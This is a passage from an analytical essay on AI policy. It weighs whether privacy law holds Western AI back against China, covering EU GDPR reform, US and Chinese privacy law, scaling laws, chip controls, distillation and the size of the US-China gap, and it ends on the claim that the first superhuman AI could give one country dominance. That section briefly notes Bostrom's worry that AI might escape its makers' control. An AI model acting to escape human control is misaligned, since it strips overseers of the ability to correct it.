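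European policy partly reflects this diagnosis. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) described a consensus in EU policy circles that catching up in AI would take public involvement and subsidies. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two members of parliament in charge of the bill said in November that Europe's problem was the size of its cloud providers, not a lack of innovation. No change to the GDPR could fix the shortage they see, though a bill about data centres would naturally stress data centres.

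### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also trying to loosen the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission expected the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 but carried out no impact assessment, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

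The most important change for AI developers is a new article that would state explicitly that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. Governments disagreed about it for most of 2026. European Law Blog records that the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where the member states meet, kept the article in February but moved it to the non-binding introduction in May. The Irish presidency restored it in September. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

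Under that position, people would keep their right to object. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but a new article would explain when pseudonymised data, which has codes in place of names, counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could make it easier for a hospital to share coded records with an AI developer. The Council also added safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI systems, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

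Lawyers disagree about how much the article on legitimate interest would change. On one reading, it only writes down what the regulators accepted in December 2024. Contributors to European Law Blog fear that it would settle part of the case-by-case test in advance and make the rest easier to pass. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the group noyb believes the article would make most AI processing lawful without consent, including the use of old chats and posts by people who were never an AI company's customers.

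Critics in the same report also doubt that the change would help European industry because, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, most EU companies lack the data and capital to take advantage of it. Many Chinese technology companies with European users also have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and the new article would apply equally to them.

The GDPR had not changed by early December 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expected to agree its own position in February. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Parliament must agree its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and the EU's Court of Justice could later strike down part of the result.

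### The United States

American federal law protects particular kinds of data. One statute covers medical records held by doctors and insurers, another covers information held by banks, and a third requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13. The medical statute usually doesn't cover a fitness app or a chatbot that learns about somebody's illness. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and its orders have sometimes covered the companies' models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms developed from users' pictures without proper consent.

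No US federal law requires an AI developer to have a legal basis for training on personal data from the open web. By mid-2026, 22 states had general privacy laws, but these mostly let people opt out of certain uses, such as the sale of their data, and usually exempt public information. An American developer that copies public web pages faces more legal risk from copyright claims than from privacy law.

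Facial data is the main exception. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and get consent before collecting scans of people's faces or fingerprints. People can sue without proving financial loss, and damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for people in photographs. In November 2021 it shut that system down and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

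This is the best American example for the privacy claim, because a large company gave up a kind of AI after a privacy case. It was also the technology that Mark Zuckerberg had warned the Senate about in 2018. But no Chinese company took over the tagging of friends on Facebook, and the law also applied to Chinese-owned companies. TikTok paid $92 million to settle claims that included violations of the same act. Clearview AI agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling its database of faces to most private American companies. It continued to sell to the police, so the settlement did little to restrict the state's use of the technology.

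A Republican bill in the House of Representatives, the SECURE Data Act, would replace the state laws with one national standard. At a hearing in June 2026, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Supporters at the hearing argued that one standard would be easier for companies to follow than 22. Critics thought the bill would weaken stronger state laws such as California's, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that opponents said the bill favoured companies over consumers.

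The bill had apparently not become law by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a Republican bill that overrides state laws is unlikely to pass in its present form.

Narrower bills have more support from both parties, and they would add restrictions. In July a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 for a bill to protect health data that the existing medical statute does not cover, such as readings from wearable devices. Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee* says the bill would stop companies from keeping more of this data than they reasonably need. In August another committee advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act as part of a package on children's safety. A supporter quoted in Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids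 Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* said the package's AI bills would ban training models on minors' data.

### China

On paper, PIPL is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it has no equivalent of legitimate interest, the legal ground on which Meta relied in Europe. A company usually needs consent to use personal information, though other grounds include contracts, legal duties and public health emergencies. Sensitive information, such as faces, medical records, bank details and people's movements, requires separate consent, so a company cannot just include the request in its general terms. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

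The law allows companies to make reasonable use of information that is lawfully public, unless the person it concerns refuses or the use would have a major effect on their rights. A developer that trains on Chinese web pages can probably rely on this provision. In practice, Chinese and European developers may therefore be in similar positions with public text, though they rely on different legal provisions.

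The state has much more freedom. PIPL covers government bodies, but they don't need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to inform people if doing so would interfere with those duties. When an agency breaks the rules, a higher agency is usually the one that tells it to stop. China has no independent regulator or court that could realistically forbid the police to build a database of faces.

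One article of PIPL requires cameras in public places to serve public security and bars anyone from using their images for another purpose without each person's separate consent. Read literally, it forbids a company to use police footage to improve its face-recognition software for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman inferred from contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 that companies were doing this. It is unclear whether they have stopped, because the police and their suppliers have little reason to report each other. The article also may not apply to algorithms that companies have already trained.

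China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply this framework to chatbots. Developers that offer services to the Chinese public must use lawful sources of training data and must have consent, or another legal ground, for any personal information in it. They may not collect unnecessary personal information from users, and they must handle requests to correct or delete it. A technical standard from 2024 goes into more detail. It tells companies to let users refuse the use of their conversations for training, and suggests that the option should be no more than four clicks away. The 2023 rules do not apply to research that a company keeps away from the public, so it can experiment first and comply before release. (They also contain political restrictions on content, which have little to do with privacy.)

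The face-recognition rules of June 2025 also combine real limits with generous exceptions. Companies need separate consent, may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do, and may not install it in hotel rooms or changing rooms. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. But the rules exempt research and the training of algorithms. A Chinese shopkeeper who wants to recognise customers therefore faces tighter rules than the company developing the software, although PIPL still applies to both.

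Enforcement can be severe. When China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2022, it listed sixteen kinds of violation, including unlawfully collecting face data on 107 million passengers, nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones, and millions of records of their ages and family relationships. The fine was between 4 and 5 per cent of Didi's turnover and close in dollar terms to the largest GDPR fine, the €1.2 billion that Meta received in 2023. The regulator also fined Didi's two most senior executives 1 million yuan each.

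Didi's New York listing had angered officials, so the fine probably punished disobedience as well as privacy violations. That makes it weak evidence that Chinese regulators protect consumers consistently. But companies that risk losing 8 billion yuan and their place in the app stores cannot collect and use personal data as they please. The regulator has also punished companies without Didi's political troubles. In 2023 it fined CNKI, a large database of academic papers, 50 million yuan for mishandling personal information. Economists have studied the costs of PIPL much less than those of the GDPR, so it is uncertain which law costs AI developers more.

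### Which firms the rules restrict, and against whom

European start-ups have the strongest complaint, mainly about American competitors. An American company can train its first model at home under few privacy rules, use it to raise money, and hire lawyers before it enters Europe. A European start-up has to comply with the GDPR from its first day. Once both sell to Europeans, the same law covers them, but the larger company can more easily afford to comply. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, which suggests that European law shapes what companies elsewhere promise.

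The European start-up's position against a Chinese company depends on where the two compete. Chinese firms with European users have to follow the GDPR, and regulators have enforced it. In January 2025 Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and that May the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for sending Europeans' data to China. But DeepSeek told the Italian authority that European law did not apply to it. Its models are also free to download, so a business in Milan can run one on its own computers without sending anything to China. European regulators have little chance of inspecting how DeepSeek trained it. A Chinese developer can therefore compete in Europe with a model whose training data might not have complied with European law. This is the most convincing form of the claim that privacy rules hold the West back, although the advantage is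 only as large as the value of the personal data that the European developer had to leave out.

The claim that privacy rules hold American companies back is weakest for language models. In the United States, companies can train on public personal data without consent or another legal ground, whereas their Chinese rivals need one or the other. Chinese regulators may often not enforce that rule, but Chinese developers can hardly be freer than companies with no such rule. Illinois does restrict private companies' collection of data for face recognition, but repealing its act would still not give American companies police footage on the Chinese scale.

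## From 2022: Language models, public text and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models soon dominated the argument about AI and national power. Kai-Fu Lee had used lending apps and shop cameras to explain China's advantage. Those systems learn from records that only their operators hold, whereas language models are first trained on text that anyone can download. In 2023 the economist Stephen Roach wrote in Project Syndicate that China had counted on abundant data and limited privacy protection to give it a structural advantage. He argued that language models presented China's leaders with a dilemma because the models benefit from the free flow of ideas.

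### What language models learn from

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the training data for Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Web pages supplied 55 per cent of it, books 30 per cent, news 10 per cent, computer code 4 per cent and Wikipedia 1 per cent. The web pages contain personal data, but a government would not need surveillance to collect anything on the list.

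For post-training, developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers, grade the model's attempts and set it realistic tasks. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes Mercor, a $10 billion company that builds datasets with human experts, and cites such datasets as a major reason models kept improving after developers had copied most of the web.

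Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. People supply only the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model produces the rest of the data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, and Matt Sheehan warned in 2019 that user data would lose value if the method spread.

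Developers can extend a limited supply of text with synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from. One method is to have a model rewrite existing pages. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) estimates what share of the training text should be rewritten material, depending on how many passes the developer makes through the data. Rewriting billions of pages takes computing power, so a developer who relies on it needs more chips.

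The balance has also shifted from pre-training towards post-training. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. These are outside estimates and partly projections, but even a much smaller shift would reduce the value of having more raw text.

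User data still matters for some purposes. When a customer corrects a chatbot or rejects its code, the developer learns where the model fails. According to an article in Lawfare, an AI laboratory could learn enough from companies' prompts and uploaded files to compete with them in their own markets. The laboratories with the most business customers gain the most from such data, whichever country they are in.

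Medicine is a better case for the data claim, because useful health records are private and governments hold many of them. *The Weakest Link*, a study by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation of what the two countries need for AI, reports that the Chinese government built a national database of its citizens' genetic and medical data to speed up biomedical research. The group thinks developers are probably already training biological models on such databases, though it gives no example.

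Cars and robots also need data that the web lacks. A self-driving system must learn from rare events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and a company with more cars on the road records more of these events. A robot hand must learn how hard to grip a wet glass, which nobody has written down. Lee's loop of more users, more data and a better product could still work in these fields. But much of what a factory robot records is industrial data, so looser privacy law would do little to increase the supply of it.

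### A scaling law from 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how much a language model gains from more text. They trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

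Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

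Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer who doubles the text therefore has to double the compute or halve the model's size. The table compares the options, first with the published constants and then with the corrected ones from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

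| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2× | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1× | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10× | 1.86 | 1.92 |

With the published constants, doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.03 if the developer also doubles the compute, but by less than 0.01 with the same compute. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers the loss by 0.07.

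Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, halving the model's size to double the training text gives a slightly worse model, so the small gain in the first set of figures probably came from those errors. The corrected constants also put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the published constants.

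Later researchers have kept revising the constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different collection of web text and set both exponents to 0.35. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found three possible readings of the original model sizes, differing by up to 15.2 per cent, and got about 20 tokens per parameter with each. A refit in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gave about 36. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), more flexible statistical methods described the original results better than Hoffmann's formula. All of these analyses support the finding that a developer with more compute should increase model size and the amount of text at about the same rate.

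The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of a particular large model. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions get worse the further a model's compute exceeds that of the models used to fit it, and today's frontier models exceed it by far. The ratio of 20 to 1 also minimizes only the compute needed to reach a given loss in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than that ratio implies, because a small model costs less to run afterwards.

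This has increased the demand for text. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* says that the datasets behind frontier models double in size about every seven months. American developers have responded partly by asking for freer use of copyrighted works.

Loss does not measure whether a model's answers are true, whether it follows instructions or whether it can finish a day's programming. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly after post-training. The formula also treats every token alike, though a trillion tokens of textbooks are surely worth more than the same number of tokens of advertisements. In an early paper cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's engineers found that the best ratio of text to parameters depends on the quality of the text.

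Extra text is of little use to a developer who lacks the compute to train on it, and this result is important for the data claim. Chinese laboratories can download nearly all the public text that American ones can, but they cannot buy the same chips.

### Chinese text and censorship

Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, according to Qian. Much of what people in China write is on WeChat, Rednote and other apps that outside crawlers cannot access, and the companies that own these apps have little reason to share it with one another. So Chinese and American developers pre-train largely on the same web text, most of it Western.

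Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks China has an advantage in access to websites. Many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or ask for a Chinese phone number linked to an identity document, while Chinese firms can read American sites with few obstacles. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* also describes Chinese developers as having all the West's public data and more of their own. The advantage is real, but American developers do not lose much by missing some Chinese text if it is such a small part of the open web.

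The group also mentions China's 700 million surveillance cameras and Zhenhua Data, a Shenzhen company that secretly compiled profiles of more than 2 million people worldwide, but this evidence has less to do with language models. Like Sheehan, the group acknowledges that American platforms draw on users in more countries.

Chinese developers have to work under censorship rules that American developers do not face. Under China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI, companies must reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful material, including political content. They have to check samples by hand and with software. Web pages that discuss Chinese politics and history frankly are the most likely to fail, so a model for the Chinese public has less training data on those subjects.

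Censorship seems to have little effect on models' general ability. Censors have little reason to remove mathematics, chemistry or computer code, and the rules do not apply to unreleased research models. Roach's dilemma is therefore milder than it looked in 2023. A government can evidently restrict what a chatbot tells people about the Communist Party and still have companies that build models good at programming.

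### Data as a factor of production

Since 2020 the Chinese government has officially called data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In October 2023 it opened a National Data Administration to coordinate the policy. On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses how officials want to make data easier to find, price, trade and use as collateral. The government would like a hospital or a lorry company to be able to register its records, sell them or borrow against them, much as a farmer can with a field. Since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to enter some of their data as an asset on their balance sheets.

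If the policy works, a developer could buy industrial or medical data that now sits unused in companies and government offices. But data is harder to sell than land. Buyers want to inspect it before they pay, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to buy it. Buyers can also copy the data and resell it. Beijing regards its security rules as necessary for a functioning market, but they give cautious owners another reason not to sell.

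The United States has similar problems and less central coordination. Staheli (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, said that American companies treat data as private property and that regulation, fear of liability and commercial incentives discourage sharing. She argued that American organisations have more trouble combining their data for national purposes, even if together they hold more or better data.

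In 2026 China stepped up its work on Chinese-language corpora, which are large, organised collections of text. *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) describes a national effort covering raw text, high-quality training sets, technical standards and rules for managing them. On 5 July the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* gave the effort a full page, with three articles calling for faster and better-coordinated progress. Analysts told Chen that language data was a "more winnable" area for China than chips, but they also saw continuing problems with scarcity, quality and standards.

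This could plausibly become a lasting advantage. Every serious developer already has the public web, so private records may set future models apart. The Chinese state can open court files, hospital scans and factory data to chosen companies, and it can pay to digitise old books when no business would find it worth the cost. China could also catch up in chips over time, while foreign rivals would still have no right to use Chinese hospital records. A lasting advantage is most plausible in medicine and manufacturing, where a model needs examples that nobody publishes.

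So far it is mostly a forecast. Qian describes China's post-training data industry as very early-stage compared with America's, and warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements. A better supply of Chinese text would help a model write good Chinese more than it would help it beat American models at programming. Most of the effort is also organising and paying for data, which a democracy could do without weakening its privacy law.

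### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The limits depended on how fast a chip calculates and exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with a slower connection that kept it within the limits. In October 2023 the department extended the limits to cover the H800, and the weaker H20 became the strongest Nvidia chip that could legally be sold in China, as Forbes Ukraine's *Реліз DeepSeek R2 затримується через дефіцит чипів Nvidia* recounts.

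Policy has changed several times since. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it reversed itself. Beijing then told Chinese companies to avoid the chip over concerns about its security and quality. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Mint also reported that smugglers had brought banned chips worth $1 billion into China in about three months of 2025.

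The shortage is still large. Just Security, a website on law and national security, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Staheli called the controls "reasonably effective" at keeping Chinese models behind the best American ones, though she said Chinese developers were narrowing the gap by adapting.

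Chinese chips cannot yet replace Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware compared Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, which performs 2 quadrillion operations a second at its fastest setting, with Nvidia's Rubin, which performs 50 quadrillion when running models. On paper, China would need 25 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. It has plenty of electricity to power them, but making so many chips and getting them to work together remains difficult.

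### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with restricted chips. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. To reduce calculation, it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and uses only 37 billion parameters for that token. DeepSeek's engineers also used less precise arithmetic and arranged the work so that the H800's slow connections delayed it less. They trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla had.

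DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so it cannot be compared with an American laboratory's total budget. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built largely by training V3 to solve problems with checkable answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, American technology shares then lost $1 trillion in value.

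R1 is mixed evidence on whether the chip controls failed, although some people took it as proof that they had. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, and its engineers became more efficient because they had to. But they also published their methods, so American developers with more chips could use them. R1 is little evidence for the data claim, since nothing in DeepSeek's account of it depends on state records or surveillance.

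DeepSeek's next model, R2, was delayed. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, and it failed to train R2 on them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run either, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* takes these details from a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. Forbes Ukraine had earlier reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance, so chips may not explain the whole delay. The episode still suggests that officials can delay a company by steering it towards a domestic product that is not ready.

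A shortage of chips also makes it hard to run a finished model for customers. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot AI admitted that its service was extremely slow. According to Mint, this is one reason Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A foreign company with enough Nvidia chips can then run the model for its own users.

### The rule of November 2026

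Chinese developers also got around the controls by renting chips abroad, training models in data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere without importing Nvidia processors. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for providing large amounts of such computing power to companies headquartered in China. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a summary of Reuters reporting, gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

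Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access abroad, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it to 2027.

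These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and companies can adapt. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 AI plan, told VOA that the effect would vary because Moonshot and Alibaba depend on foreign data centres more than others. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

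### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and uses them as examples for its own model. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters, and it can save a lot of money on experts. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

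In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' protected reasoning. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. According to GSMinfo, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and found that developers were training models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems.

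It is hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models trail American ones by such a regular interval that repeated distillation is a better explanation than independent invention. The institute thinks the American lead might be far longer without distillation. But a regular lag could also arise if Chinese engineers read the same research and needed a few extra months to get enough chips. The institute is also campaigning for tougher action against distillation.

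The delays of late 2026 are better evidence. One of Reuters' sources said stronger safeguards at American companies had delayed GLM-5.5, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly affect post-training and so slow updates between major models. He expected limits on remote computing to have a larger effect on the pre-training of new flagship models.

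Chinese laboratories also buy training data openly from American companies. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington restricts sales of chips but not of specialised data from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. He wants the government to use existing law to stop these data sales. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Tencent sought data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

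Two entrepreneurs in the business gave Forbes the $500 million figure, based on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is only a rough guide. It averages about $83 million per laboratory, less than a tenth of what Hovde says a leading laboratory spends in total on annotated data. Chinese developers presumably buy from Chinese suppliers as well. The individual contracts also seem modest, since Chinese laboratories provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in one quarter of 2026.

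Contrary to the data claim of 2018, Chinese developers are seeking American data. They seem willing to buy it, or to break a competitor's terms of use by distilling its models. But ChinaTalk doubts that America's lead in specialised data will last, because data companies can sell to both sides and hackers can steal their data. Mercor itself suffered a breach.

### How far behind China is

Researchers measure the American lead in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. On this measure, Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Tom's Hardware reports that the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn of 2026 and put the difference at six to seven months.

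In the summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a shorter gap, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The best Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute based the estimate on cybersecurity tasks, so it may not hold for other kinds of work. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies succeeded in blocking distillation.

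The size of the gap depends heavily on when models are compared, because developers release their best models months apart. It shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows again until the next one. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026. By late November, Anthropic's newest model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Intelligence Index, although the index had by then added tests on which Chinese models did relatively badly. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

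Some of the most optimistic figures for China are differences in test scores, which people sometimes read as differences in time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, Business Today reported. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. That figure comes from a single test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Only three of the 15 models in that ranking were Chinese. When several models score above 80 out of 100, the best one has little room to pull ahead, and a harder test may show a much wider gap.

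Gul gives a different reason not to judge China by its best model alone. He thinks the United States has three leading companies, while China has dozens that take turns leading, so the failure of one would matter less. That may make China's position more secure, but if several companies share a limited supply of chips, each could have too few to train the largest models. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be early tests of how much the new restrictions on overseas computing have changed the gap.

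## From 2023: Would the first superhuman AI give one country dominance?

American AI developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the dominance claim is right, superhuman AI could make even that short a lead impossible to overcome.

### How the claim reached Washington

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought much depended on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had properly begun, and it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, several projects would go through the change together and none would dominate. A project with that advantage could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy.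 In his account, the leading project might belong to a company or any government. He was at least as worried that AI would escape its makers' control.

By 2023 Anthropic had made a version of the claim to investors, telling them in a pitch document that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the document as an example of what it calls the dominance doctrine. It is early to judge the prediction, but no company had a clear lead by late November 2026, when Anthropic led one major ranking of models and Google another.

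Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the claim into an argument about China. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expected vastly superhuman AI about a year later, and wrote that the United States had to reach it first. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund at the same time, so he had a financial stake in AI's importance.

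That October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough, because its holder could turn it into a lasting one.

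In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the commission's top recommendation of the year, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. At the time, most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, a goal that does not require a race to superhuman AI.

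Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted much of the dominance claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. They wrote that a country with sole possession of superhuman AI might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage any country that tried to get it alone. So by 2025 people were using the same claim to argue both for and against an all-out race.

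### Whether AI can speed up AI research

For the claim to hold, AI has to speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes worth years of progress. The leading country then has to turn that progress into weapons or economic power before its rivals can respond.

AI research is a promising place for such an acceleration because much of it consists of writing and running software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it has arguably begun, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. They cite *PostTrainBench*, a March 2026 study in which Ben Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours and one Nvidia chip to post-train a small language model. The best agent's models scored 23 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for the original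 developers' released versions. Those developers had far more time and computing power, and agents have improved since, but the study suggests that in early 2026 agents could do some of this work but were far from replacing the people who do it.

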